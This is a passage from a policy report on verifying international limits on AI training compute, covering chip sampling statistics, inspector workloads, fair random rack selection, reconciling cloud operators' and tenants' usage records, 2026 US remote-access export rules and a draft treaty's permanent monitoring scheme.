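The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights (the settings that training adjusts) in the chip's memory. The chip would need to keep only a hash of each snapshot, a short code that changes if any weight changes. The developer would keep the weights themselves and a training transcript, which records the data, code and intermediate versions that produced them.

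Inspectors later pick chips at random, check that each one matches its entry in the register and that nobody has altered its firmware, and copy its hashes. The developer must produce weights that match each hash and a transcript that leads to those weights. Inspectors can work out how large the run was and whether it followed the rules from the transcript. A hash that the developer cannot explain is evidence of a violation. Shavit also proposes a directory of who owns each chip, because inspectors cannot sample chips they do not know about.

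A large run would leave snapshots on most of the chips it used, and inspectors need to find only one of them. If M of N chips took part, one random draw misses them with probability 1 − M/N. The sample needed for a detection probability p is therefore

chips to examine = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives this formula as a close approximation to Shavit's own. Shavit works out the share M/N from computing power, as H ÷ (a × T × C). Here H is the smallest run that inspectors must catch, a is the speed of one chip, T is the length of the period and C is the number of chips. Shavit's equation also allows for chips that took part but saved no snapshot. The table gives sample sizes from the simpler formula.

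| Share of chips used in the run | Sample for 90% detection | Sample for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

When a run uses a small share of the chips, the number inspectors must sample for a 95% chance of picking at least one chip from the run is roughly three divided by that share. For a run on 20% of the chips, Shavit estimates a sample of about a dozen.

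The 100,000-chip site in the earlier examples can perform about 10^26 FLOP in a month, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would use just under a tenth of that. Inspectors would need to sample 30 chips to have a 95% chance of catching it. The method also works when several sites pool their chips. If inspectors sampled 30 chips at each of 50 such sites, they would have about a 94% chance of catching a 10^25 FLOP run spread evenly over all 50, although the chance at any single site would be under 6%.

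Short runs are harder to catch. Suppose each chip saves a snapshot at random times, once every ten days on average. Only about 26% of the chips in a three-day run would hold a snapshot from it, and the sample needed to catch a run on 20% of the site's chips would rise from 14 chips to 57. More frequent snapshots would solve this, but they take up storage and may slow the chips down.

### How much of the plan exists

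The hardest part still missing is a reliable way to test a training transcript. Inspectors could not repeat a training run that took months, so they would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of it on a trusted computing cluster, as in compute accounting. They would also need to know that the developer had not made up a transcript of a smaller, permitted run that appears to end in the same weights. Shavit left this problem open.

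Other parts are closer to use. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia's chips already offer "confidential computing", which can restrict a chip to approved code without exposing the data. It may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, though. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test a secure add-on processor for existing chips in less than two years. Most of the other technical mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research.

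Some later proposals would make a prohibited run impractical instead of reconstructing it afterwards. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests requiring operators to prove that more than 95% of their computing went to assigned tasks, or wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. Its guess is that developers would need at least a year to find a way around such measures, unless AI greatly sped up the research. Inspectors would still have to sample chips to confirm that the measures were working.

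### A general rule for the size of a sample

The formula above applies when inspectors can draw the same chip more than once. A slightly different rule applies when they draw each item at most once, whether the items are chips, racks, cables or log entries.

Suppose that r of N items are false and inspectors draw n of them. Any one false item escapes with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, a second one escapes with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), because one fewer item remains, and so on for all r. Replacing the denominators with their average, N − (r − 1)/2, gives the approximate probability β of missing every false item:

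β ≈ [1 − n ÷ (N − (r − 1)/2)]^r

Solving this for n gives the sample size:

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/r)) × (N − (r − 1)/2)

For 95% detection, β is 0.05. The table applies the rule to a run that uses a fifth of the chips at a 10,000-chip site, and to two kinds of false declaration at a site with 100,000 chips in racks of 72.

| Violation | N | r | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run uses 20% of the chips | 10,000 chips | 2,000 chips | 14 chips |
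| The operator misreports 1% of the chips, scattered at random | 100,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 298 chips |
| The same number of false chips fills whole racks | 1,389 racks | 14 racks | 267 racks |

### Why it matters how false chips are grouped

Inspectors have to draw 267 of the 1,389 racks, or 19%, but only 298 of the 100,000 chips, or 0.3%. The share of racks is larger because there are only 14 false racks to find. When false chips fill whole racks, checking one chip shows whether its rack is false, so checking the other 71 adds no information.

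An inspectorate could save walking time by checking every chip in a few racks. Five racks hold 360 chips, more than the 298 in the random sample. The next table shows how well this shortcut works.

| Method | Chips read | Detection if false chips are scattered | Detection if they fill 14 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 298 chips drawn one by one | 298 | 95% | 95% |
| Every chip in 5 racks | 360 | 97% | 5% |
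| One chip in each of 267 racks | 267 | 93% | 95% |
| Every chip in 267 racks | 19,224 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Inspecting the five racks works very well if the false chips are scattered, but has a 95% chance of finding none if they are grouped. A violator would probably group them, because removing a whole rack is easier than taking one chip from each of a thousand racks, and the chips in a rack are already wired to work together.

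Drawing chips one by one avoids the problem, since a chip's position does not affect its chance of selection. But it saves little walking, because 298 random chips would be spread over about 268 racks. Inspectors could instead draw 267 racks and read two or three random chips in each. The extra readings would take little time and would help if a violator had replaced only some of the chips in a rack.

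### What inspectors check on each chip

Dummy servers may already have fooled people who were counting them. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against three people over servers allegedly diverted to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). The servers were sold by Super Micro, an American manufacturer that is not a defendant. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the team was shown dummies after the real servers had gone to China.

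That December, just before a US Commerce Department inspection, a recording allegedly shows the broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that workers moved the stickers from real servers to empty shells. Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Another defendant, Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty.

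If the allegations are true, a larger sample would not have helped in August, because the team had already counted all 2,107 servers. Switching on a few to run a short test program would have exposed the dummies. The sampling formulas assume that inspectors recognise every false item they examine. If they recognise only half, the sample needed to detect a 1% violation doubles to about 600 chips, and if they recognise a tenth, it grows to about 3,000.

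An AI inspectorate could combine several checks. The times below are assumptions for a pair of inspectors working with the operator's staff.

| Check | What inspectors do | What could defeat it | Time per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence and label | Open the rack, find the chip's server and read its serial number | A dummy with a real label | 5 minutes |
| Electronic identity | Send the chip a random number, which it signs with a secret key | A key copied from the real chip | 5 minutes |
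| Firmware | Compare a hash of the firmware with the approved version | Altered hardware that reports a false hash | 10 minutes |
| Logs | Copy the saved hashes for later analysis | Firmware that skipped some snapshots | 10 minutes |
| Physical tampering | Remove the server, open it and compare the parts with a reference | Changes inside the chip itself | 4 hours |

The electronic identity check would expose an empty shell, which a label check cannot do. The electronic check depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart call theft of that key the main security problem for chips that report their own location.

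Baker distinguishes between inspections for missing chips and inspections for undeclared ones, and the two need different lists to sample from. To find missing chips, inspectors sample serial numbers from the declaration and ask to see those chips. This method can't select undeclared chips, because they have no entry in the declaration. To find those, inspectors have to sample positions on the floor and check whatever is there against the declaration.

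Inspectors can also count the racks, which is quick even at a large site, and compare the total with the declaration. Baker proposes that they look for chips in rooms that supposedly contain none, and watch the exits so that nobody moves equipment out of a room before they reach it. An operator could still explain a missing chip by saying that it left the day before. To rule out this excuse, Baker proposes requiring every chip to stay at a site for a minimum time, as in the IAEA's mailbox scheme.

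### Inspector-days for one site

The assumed times allow a rough estimate for a site with 100,000 chips. Suppose inspectors work in pairs and spend six hours a day at the racks and the rest on security, escorts and notes. Suppose also that each visit needs ten inspector-days for the opening briefing, the rack count, a tour of the building and the report.

| Purpose of the visit | Sample | Time per chip | Total inspector-days |
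|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a run on 20% of the chips | 14 chips | 30 minutes | 12 |
| The same, with each server opened | 14 chips | 4.5 hours | 31 |
| Find 1% of chips missing or replaced by dummies | 298 chips | 10 minutes | 27 |
| Find altered firmware on 1% of chips | 298 chips | 30 minutes | 60 |

A team of six could finish the smallest visit in two days and the largest in ten. Opening all 298 servers would raise the total to about 457 inspector-days, so inspectors would probably save that check for a few chips or for servers that already looked suspicious. If the 30-minute check took an hour, the last visit in the table would need 109 inspector-days instead of 60.

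These visits are long by nuclear standards, but they have precedents. An IAEA verification took a little under five days of inspectors' time on average in 2023. Baker cites an IAEA account in which a full inventory at a large nuclear facility takes up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, or as many as 140 inspector-days.

Shavit assumes that one inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year and estimates that about 232 inspectors would be needed. At the 30-minute rate, an inspector examines six chips a day and would have to spend about 167 days a year at the racks to reach 1,000. IAEA inspectors averaged about 51 days a year on site. An AI inspector who worked the same number of days would examine only about 300 chips a year, which would raise Shavit's total to about 760 inspectors. Reading chips electronically in batches could reduce that number.

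### Chips in use and chips that fail

Most of the chips that inspectors draw will be busy. Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. At that rate, the operator would lose 29,800 chip-days to a sample of 298, or 0.08% of a 100,000-chip site's yearly total. If computing rents for $2 per chip-hour, the lost time is worth about $1.4 million per visit, compared with about $67,000 for a sample of 14.

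Baker's assumption seems reasonable when inspectors remove a server from a rack of 72 chips. It is probably too high when they only read a log, and too low if removing one server halts a training run on thousands of chips. The operator could avoid most of that loss by waiting until the run next saves its progress, which large runs do regularly. Inspectors could seal the rack as soon as they select it, to prevent changes during the wait.

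Failed chips cause a different problem, because even an honest site's register is never completely up to date. Suppose 5% of the chips at a 100,000-chip site fail and are replaced each year, or about 14 a day. If the operator updates the register weekly, as many as 96 entries could be wrong just before an update. An inspector who sampled 298 chips at that point would have about a 25% chance of finding at least one mismatch. With daily updates, the chance would fall to about 4%.

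A single mismatch should therefore lead to a search for the missing chip before anyone makes an accusation. The inspectorate could also agree to overlook one unexplained mismatch, but it would then have to sample about 470 chips to keep the same 95% chance of catching a 1% violation.

Repairs also give a violator an excuse to destroy evidence, since it could label a chip used in a prohibited run a "failure" and remove it from the site along with its snapshots. The operator should have to keep failed chips in a sealed store until inspectors have read their snapshots. For chips that no longer work, Baker suggests that inspectors or cameras watch the destruction. Destroying the evidence of a large run would be expensive, because a violator that had used 20,000 of 100,000 chips would have to get rid of more than 19,000 of them to cut its risk of being caught by a 14-chip sample below 10%.

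### Trade secrets and false records

A serial number reveals almost nothing about a developer's work, and a random sample reveals less about the site than a full inventory would. Governments have accepted greater exposure before. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that states let nuclear inspectors work near sensitive equipment.

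Model weights and training transcripts are much more sensitive. Hashes protect the weights until a developer has to explain them. After that, their protection depends on the trusted cluster. If inspectors could copy data from the cluster, a rival might obtain a model that cost billions of dollars to train, but if the host controlled it, the host could falsify the results. The inspectors' reading devices raise the same concern on a smaller scale. Inspectors could address this by bringing several identical devices, letting the host pick one at random to take apart, and using another.

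Even genuine snapshots can be hard to interpret. A chip that serves customers also holds model weights, so the developer would have to account for models trained years ago or by somebody else. Many companies use openly published models and have no transcript for them. Inspectors could keep a list of hashes of known models, but even a slight adjustment to one of these models would change its hashes, and the developer would need a transcript of the adjustment.

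A violator could also tell the truth about most of its work and hide a little. Scher and Thiergart propose a physical restriction that would make the hidden part less useful. Chips would have fast connections within groups of, for example, 128, and very slow ones between groups. The site could still run models for users but could not efficiently combine its groups for a large training run. Inspectors could verify the restriction without seeing any code by tracing the cables of a random sample of groups.

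### A random draw that both sides trust

These sample sizes assume that the draw is random. If the inspectorate chooses the racks by itself, the host may suspect inspectors of using a supposedly random sample to reach racks that interest an intelligence agency. If the host chooses, it can leave out racks it wants to hide. The OPCW's Director-General runs the draw for chemical plants, but the United States and China might not agree on someone they both trust.

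The inspectors and the host can draw a rack fairly without trusting each other. Each side secretly picks a number from 1 to 1,389 and gives the other a sealed record of it. They open both records and add the numbers, subtracting 1,389 if the total is above 1,389. If the inspectors picked 812 and the host picked 1,004, the total is 1,816 and the draw selects rack 427. As long as one side picks at random, every rack has the same chance of being selected, whatever number the other side picks.

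Repeating this 267 times would be tedious. Instead, each side could contribute one very long number. They could combine the two numbers in the same way and feed the result into a published program that produces the whole sample. Each side could run the program on its own computer, and the two could then compare lists. They could exchange hashes of their numbers as the sealed record, provided the numbers are long enough that nobody can find them by trying every possibility. Rolling ten-sided dice in front of both teams would also produce a suitable starting number.

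The order of events matters as much as the arithmetic. The operator has to hand over a numbered list of racks before the draw so that it can't renumber them afterwards. Inspectors should be at the exits before the draw begins, and they should draw the racks in small batches so that staff do not have hours to move real chips into the selected racks.

The host could still bias the draw by refusing to open its record after seeing the inspectors' number, perhaps blaming a computer fault. If the parties then started again, the host could keep refusing until it liked the result. The agreement should therefore say that if one side fails to open its record, the other side chooses the racks.

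## Inspecting developers that rent their computing

Inspectors can learn which chips are in a building by checking a random sample. But many AI developers train their models in buildings and on chips that belong to other companies, so the landlord, the operator and the developer each hold part of the evidence. Inspectors would have to compare the records of all three to find out whether a developer exceeded a training limit. US export rules have begun to make companies collect some of the information inspectors would need.

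### Who controls the Abilene campus

At least five companies are involved in OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. As the companies and the press described the arrangement in 2024 and 2025, the energy company Lancium owns the land. Crusoe, a data centre developer, built the campus and owns the buildings jointly with outside investors. Oracle leases the buildings and operates the Nvidia chips inside them. OpenAI rents the computing from Oracle.

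| Company | Role | What it can show inspectors | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe | Owner | Electricity use, entry records and deliveries | Whose work the chips were doing |
| Oracle | Operator | Number of chips and the hours assigned to each customer | What a customer trained |
| OpenAI | Tenant | Code, training records and model weights | That its list of jobs and sites is complete |

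Inspecting only Crusoe, Oracle or OpenAI would prove little. At Crusoe, inspectors could confirm that a building had used 100 megawatts for two months, but either a prohibited training run or a popular chatbot could use that much. Oracle could show that it had assigned 50,000 chips to OpenAI, but not normally what OpenAI had used them for, because customers that rent whole servers do not usually let the operator read their files. OpenAI could produce complete records of one permitted run and leave out another run that it had carried out on a different company's chips.

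Anthropic spreads its work more widely. By the end of 2025 it had arrangements to use Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia chips in Microsoft's cloud, and had announced data centres of its own with a smaller company, Fluidstack. Inspectors could account for every chip at Amazon's site in Indiana and still miss most of what Anthropic trained that year. They would also have to convert each operator's chip-hours into FLOP before adding them up, because the three kinds of chip run at different speeds.

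Some developers own and operate their sites. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres and trains models, so all three sets of records come from one company. Agreement between those records is then weaker evidence, and inspectors would need data from outside the company, such as the electricity supplier's meter readings.

### Matching the operator's records with the tenant's

Suppose an operator's records show that a tenant had 50,000 chips for 60 days. That is 50,000 × 60 × 24, or 72 million chip-hours. The tenant's own register accounts for 60 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the missing 12 million chip-hours could have produced

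12,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

How serious the gap is depends on the limit. The gap is enough computing for a run well above 10^25 FLOP, but only about a sixth of what a run at 10^26 needs. Ordinary causes could also explain all of it. The next table uses assumed amounts to show how quickly such causes add up.

| Possible cause | Missing chip-hours | Evidence that could confirm it |
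|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips started work 15 days late | 3.6 million | Delivery records and the owner's power data |
| 5% of chip-hours went to failures and repairs | 3.6 million | The operator's repair log |
| 3% went to crashed jobs that the tenant left out | 2.2 million | Error reports from the jobs |
| 2% went to spare chips waiting to replace failed ones | 1.4 million | The operator's record of idle servers |
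| Total | 10.8 million | |

If inspectors confirmed all four, 1.2 million chip-hours would remain unexplained, enough for about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That amount is small enough to clear the tenant under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, provided it had no similar gaps elsewhere, but too large to clear it under a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

The owner's electricity records offer a partial check on claims that chips were idle. At roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, including the rest of the server, 72 million chip-hours of full use would take 72 gigawatt-hours. If idle chips drew a third as much power, 12 million idle chip-hours would reduce the total to 64 gigawatt-hours. A good meter should detect that 11% difference, though ordinary jobs also vary in how heavily they use the chips. The meter could help inspectors tell idle chips from busy ones, but it could not help them tell a secret training run from unreported work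 for customers.

A careful violator would leave no gap. The tenant receives the operator's bills, so it knows what total its register must match and could enter 12 million chip-hours of invented customer work. Matching totals therefore catches omissions and careless lies, but to catch a false description, inspectors would still have to test individual entries, for example by rerunning part of a job or sampling chips for saved traces of it.

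Comparing the operator's records with the tenant's is still worthwhile, because it forces a violator to write down a specific lie that inspectors can test. The two companies would also have to keep their records consistent, which is difficult if they act on their own but much easier if their government orders both to cooperate. The comparison would be more reliable when the companies answer to different governments.

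### Training runs split between operators and countries

Inspectors would have to add up unexplained hours across operators as well as across sites. If a developer split the missing 12 million chip-hours equally among four operators, each gap would be enough for only about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below a limit of 10^25.

A developer could split a training run across several sites without fast connections between them. It could train a model at one site for 20 days, copy it to a second for another 20 and finish at a third. Saving a model with a trillion weights so that training can continue might take about 16 terabytes. An ordinary data centre link of 10 gigabits a second could move that in less than four hours. Inspectors looking for several sites working at the same time would miss this kind of run.

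A common customer identifier would let the inspectorate add up one developer's use across operators. Financial regulators introduced a similar system after the 2008 financial crisis, the Legal Entity Identifier. This 20-character code identifies a company in the same way to every bank and regulator, with information about its parent companies. If every large computing contract carried such a code, the inspectorate could compare the combined usage reported by operators with the developer's own total, without giving any operator its competitors' customer lists.

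An identifier for the renting company alone would be easy to evade. A developer could rent through four subsidiaries, or buy from a reseller that appears in the operator's records as the customer. The identifier would have to trace through every reseller to the final user, and then to that user's ultimate parent company. Training records should also include a hash of the weights at the start of each job. If a run at one site began with weights produced at another, inspectors could count the two runs as one.

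Some split runs would remain hard to find. An operator in a country outside the agreement might report nothing, and two unrelated companies could secretly work on the same model. The first problem is smaller if states must require their developers to declare all foreign computing, because inspectors could then treat an undeclared foreign contract as a violation in itself. They would still need a tip or a payment record to discover the contract.

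### What became of the know-your-customer proposals

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies renting out AI computing follow "know your customer" rules similar to those for banks. Providers would identify customers above a computing threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the US government. The threshold would change over time so that the rules kept up with frontier development without burdening ordinary customers. Egan and Heim argued that control over rented computing can be more precise than control over chip sales, because a provider can cut off access at any time but a seller cannot easily recover a chip.

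*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), proposed that providers secure AI systems, verify what customers were doing and act against violations, as well as keep records. Heim and colleagues argued that providers could estimate how much computing a job used, and whether it was training or inference, mostly from information they already have. If they are right, Oracle could give inspectors both estimates for a run at Abilene, along with the number of chips it had assigned, without opening OpenAI's files. The estimates would be less reliable if a tenant tried to disguise its work.

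In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some of those customers' large training runs. In January 2025, while the rule was still a proposal, President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI reporting requirement.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued that same month, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and given easier terms to approved data centre operators. According to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US trade regulations, one class of approved company could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside a listed group of countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. The calculation included the company's parents and subsidiaries, so an operator could not have avoided the limits by dividing its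 chips among affiliates. The limits did not cover a tenant's total use across several operators. The government never enforced the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule's formal repeal in November 2026 also removed the approval scheme for data centres.

Customer checks have survived mainly as conditions on chip exports. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed chips such as Nvidia's H200 to be sold to China with case-by-case approval. The Bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, required the Chinese buyer to screen its customers for unauthorised remote use. The exporter also had to list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other places. These conditions show who has access to the chips, but not how much training each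 user does.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips abroad

Until recently, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips appeared free to rent them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in countries near China imported large numbers of chips to meet this demand. The Bureau had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider shipped nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

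The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Its restrictions apply to chips for "overseas data centers that remotely supply significant volumes of compute" to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

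A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

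The rule also tries to prevent companies from splitting their use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit covers "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unified whole. Ten unconnected data centres might not count as linked. If a developer rented 750 H100s at each and trained its model on one group after another, it would still need over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. If it found a way to use all ten groups together, it would need about 39 days, though the connections required might make the sites "linked". A limit on each customer's total use would cover both cases.

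The rule otherwise covers much of the rental chain. It applies to access through an intermediary, and chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it can also apply when someone else rents the chips to train a model for a restricted company. If a purchaser cannot or will not supply enough information, the seller must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead.

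Operators may struggle to supply that information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know who their customers' customers are and how they use the computing, but existing contracts may not give operators the right to ask. Data centres already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An AI agreement would need a similar transition period so that operators could rewrite their contracts to allow disclosure to inspectors.

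Customer checks cannot replace inspection, as one exemption shows. The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users. Companies must report their use of the exemption, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). But the same customer could use the same chips to train a language model, so someone would have to examine the work itself to tell the difference.

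The rule's legal basis is also open to dispute. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote access. The Bureau now argues that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. An AI agreement should explicitly cover the sale of computing time to avoid the same uncertainty.

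Even if its legal basis were secure, the rule would have a different purpose from an AI agreement. It restricts customers because of where their parent company is based. A common training limit would apply equally to an American developer using an American site, a case that an export rule for overseas data centres does not cover. The useful precedent is the rule's duty to trace customers through intermediaries to their ultimate owners.

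### Export end-use checks

The Bureau also has experience visiting foreign companies. In an end-use check, an official confirms that a buyer exists, has the exported goods and uses them as promised. The Bureau reported about 1,500 checks in dozens of countries in its 2023 fiscal year. Around a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, each covering a region, do much of this work, with help from other embassy staff and from agents who travel from the United States.

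That is more than seven times the OPCW's 200 industry visits a year. But the comparison makes the American programme look better than it is, because its checks cover many kinds of controlled goods and usually concern particular purchases, while an OPCW team examines a whole plant's activities. An officer who looks for a shipment of servers can establish that they arrived, though a smuggler may defeat even that check with dummies, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. Even if the servers are genuine, the officer still has to examine the operator's customer records to learn who is using them from abroad.

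These checks also need the host government's cooperation. In China, the commerce ministry has to arrange them. Under a policy from October 2022, the Bureau starts restricting a company's access to American goods if the host government prevents a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List, where most exports require a licence that the Bureau often refuses. An AI agreement could set a similar fixed deadline, but the penalty would have less effect on a country that makes its own chips.

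### What inspectors should treat as one unit

Inspectors who work only site by site can count chips but will miss training that moves between buildings. Inspecting by operator covers all of an operator's sites together, but Anthropic's work would still be split among several operators. Inspecting by developer matches what a training limit restricts, which is the developer's total, but a developer could hide a site or a contract from inspectors who relied on its own records.

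The best unit to inspect is therefore a linked set of one developer, every operator it rents from and every site where it had chips during the same period. Inspectors could choose a site by lottery instead of visiting them all, count its chips, obtain the operator's usage records and compare them with the developer's register. Meanwhile, the inspectorate's office staff would add up each large developer's use across all its operators. If there are 10 to 20 such developers and each has five operators, the staff would have 50 to 100 accounts to reconcile in each period.

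To limit the work, operators could report only customers above a certain size. At the 50,000-chip site, a customer with 1% of the chips for 60 days could perform about 10^24 FLOP. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the inspectorate might ignore a single customer of that size, but ten such customers with the same parent company could reach the limit together. The operator should therefore add up the computing used by related customers before applying the reporting threshold.

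Companies would object that a linked inspection reveals more than a visit to one building, since usage records could expose a developer's plans and an operator's prices. Inspectors could do most of the comparison with customer codes, dates and chip-hours, without seeing prices or model weights. If the totals did not match, inspectors could ask for details of only the unexplained period. Evaluators placed inside a developer's laboratory might help explain its records, but would still need the operators' figures to know whether those records were complete.

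A version of the IAEA's mailbox scheme could protect the records before a visit. Operators would send usage totals to the inspectorate every day, and tenants would declare each job when it started. After the lottery selected a site, inspectors could ask for the owner's power data and the related records from all three companies on the same day.

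## Permanent inspectors and installed monitoring in place of visits

If a violator can finish a prohibited training run in three days, monthly visits will miss most such runs. Some proposals would therefore keep inspectors at AI sites all the time, or install devices that record what the chips do. Permanent monitoring of every site that matters would also end the argument over which sites to visit. But it would need far more inspectors than occasional visits do, or equipment that engineers have not yet built.

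### The draft treaty's 16-chip threshold

The most detailed plan for permanent monitoring is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published it in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

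Monitoring would apply to every "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of AI chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the threshold, and so would a single rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24, so a violator with only unmonitored chips would have to run them for a long time or link many small clusters.

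Nobody has a reliable count of clusters this small, but a rough estimate is possible. If the large sites that Epoch AI lists hold 45% of the world's AI compute, the total in September 2026 was about 31 million H100-equivalents. If 1% of that were in clusters averaging 100 H100-equivalents, there would be about 3,100 of them, or about 15,500 if the share were 5%.

The draft treaty would avoid having to monitor thousands of small clusters by requiring owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents to move their chips to monitored facilities. The owners would then use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The chips from the 3,100 clusters in the example would fill only 31 buildings holding 10,000 each. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private ownership.

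States would have 120 days to find and consolidate all covered clusters. An appendix to the draft contains a slower forecast, in which authorities would be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth, but would need until the second year for clusters of 16 to 100. The slower forecast seems more realistic, because satellites cannot pick out such small clusters and authorities would depend heavily on sales records, owners' reports and informants.

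The threshold would also have to fall as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, the rate the drafters cite, the threshold would have to be below two H100s after two years to give the same protection. The drafters would therefore also ban research into more efficient training, and put American and Chinese auditors in organisations where such research seemed most likely.

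### What permanent inspectors would do

States would accept continuous checks at each declared site by a mix of inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared jobs. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to give written approval at the site before any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If the treaty's technical body could not establish what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

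Under the draft treaty's switch-off rule, an operator that kept inspectors out would lose the use of its chips, whereas under a system of visits it could carry on working. The rule would also give a host government a reason to keep the inspectorate funded, which states that pay the OPCW late do not have.

The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could probably block an order to switch off its own chips. Either could also prevent a challenge inspection on its own territory, because both would have to agree to it. At the OPCW, no single state can block a challenge inspection.

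The drafters cite several precedents. The IAEA has about 400 radiation detectors and other sensors besides its cameras and seals. American meat companies cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of a former missile plant in the other country for 13 years, weighing and sometimes x-raying vehicles large enough to carry a missile.

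Meat inspection is the closest precedent for the switch-off rule, although the inspectors and the companies are in the same country. The missile treaty is better evidence that rivals will host each other's inspectors for years. Up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived near the plant at Magna, Utah, and up to 30 Americans near the one at Votkinsk, but both groups stayed outside the factory buildings. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could stop chips from leaving, but they could not tell what the chips were computing.

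### Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. They have an office on site, choose what to look at each day and read the plant's records. Specialists visit for more technical inspections. The NRC has long limited a posting to seven years so that inspectors do not grow too close to the staff they supervise.

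In the mid-2020s the NRC charged plants about $300 an hour for inspections. If each works 1,500 chargeable hours a year, two resident inspectors would cost about $900,000 a year. At $1.15 to the euro, that would pay for about seven visits at the OPCW's average cost or 16 at the IAEA's. Residents therefore cost more than one or two visits a year but far less than very frequent visits, such as the roughly 120 a year needed to catch three-day training runs.

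Keeping one inspector on duty at a site day and night takes about five people, not two, because a year has 8,760 hours and each person works 1,750. The table applies both staffing levels to the site counts given earlier.

| Sites covered | Inspectors needed for two residents at each | Inspectors needed for one always on duty at each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 150 |
| 99 | 198 | 495 |
| 480 | 960 | 2,400 |
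| 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

An inspectorate with about 275 inspectors, as the IAEA had in 2018, could station two permanently at each of the 99 sites on Epoch's list, but not at each of 480 sites. If the United States and China each wanted their own pair at every site, the number of inspectors needed would double.

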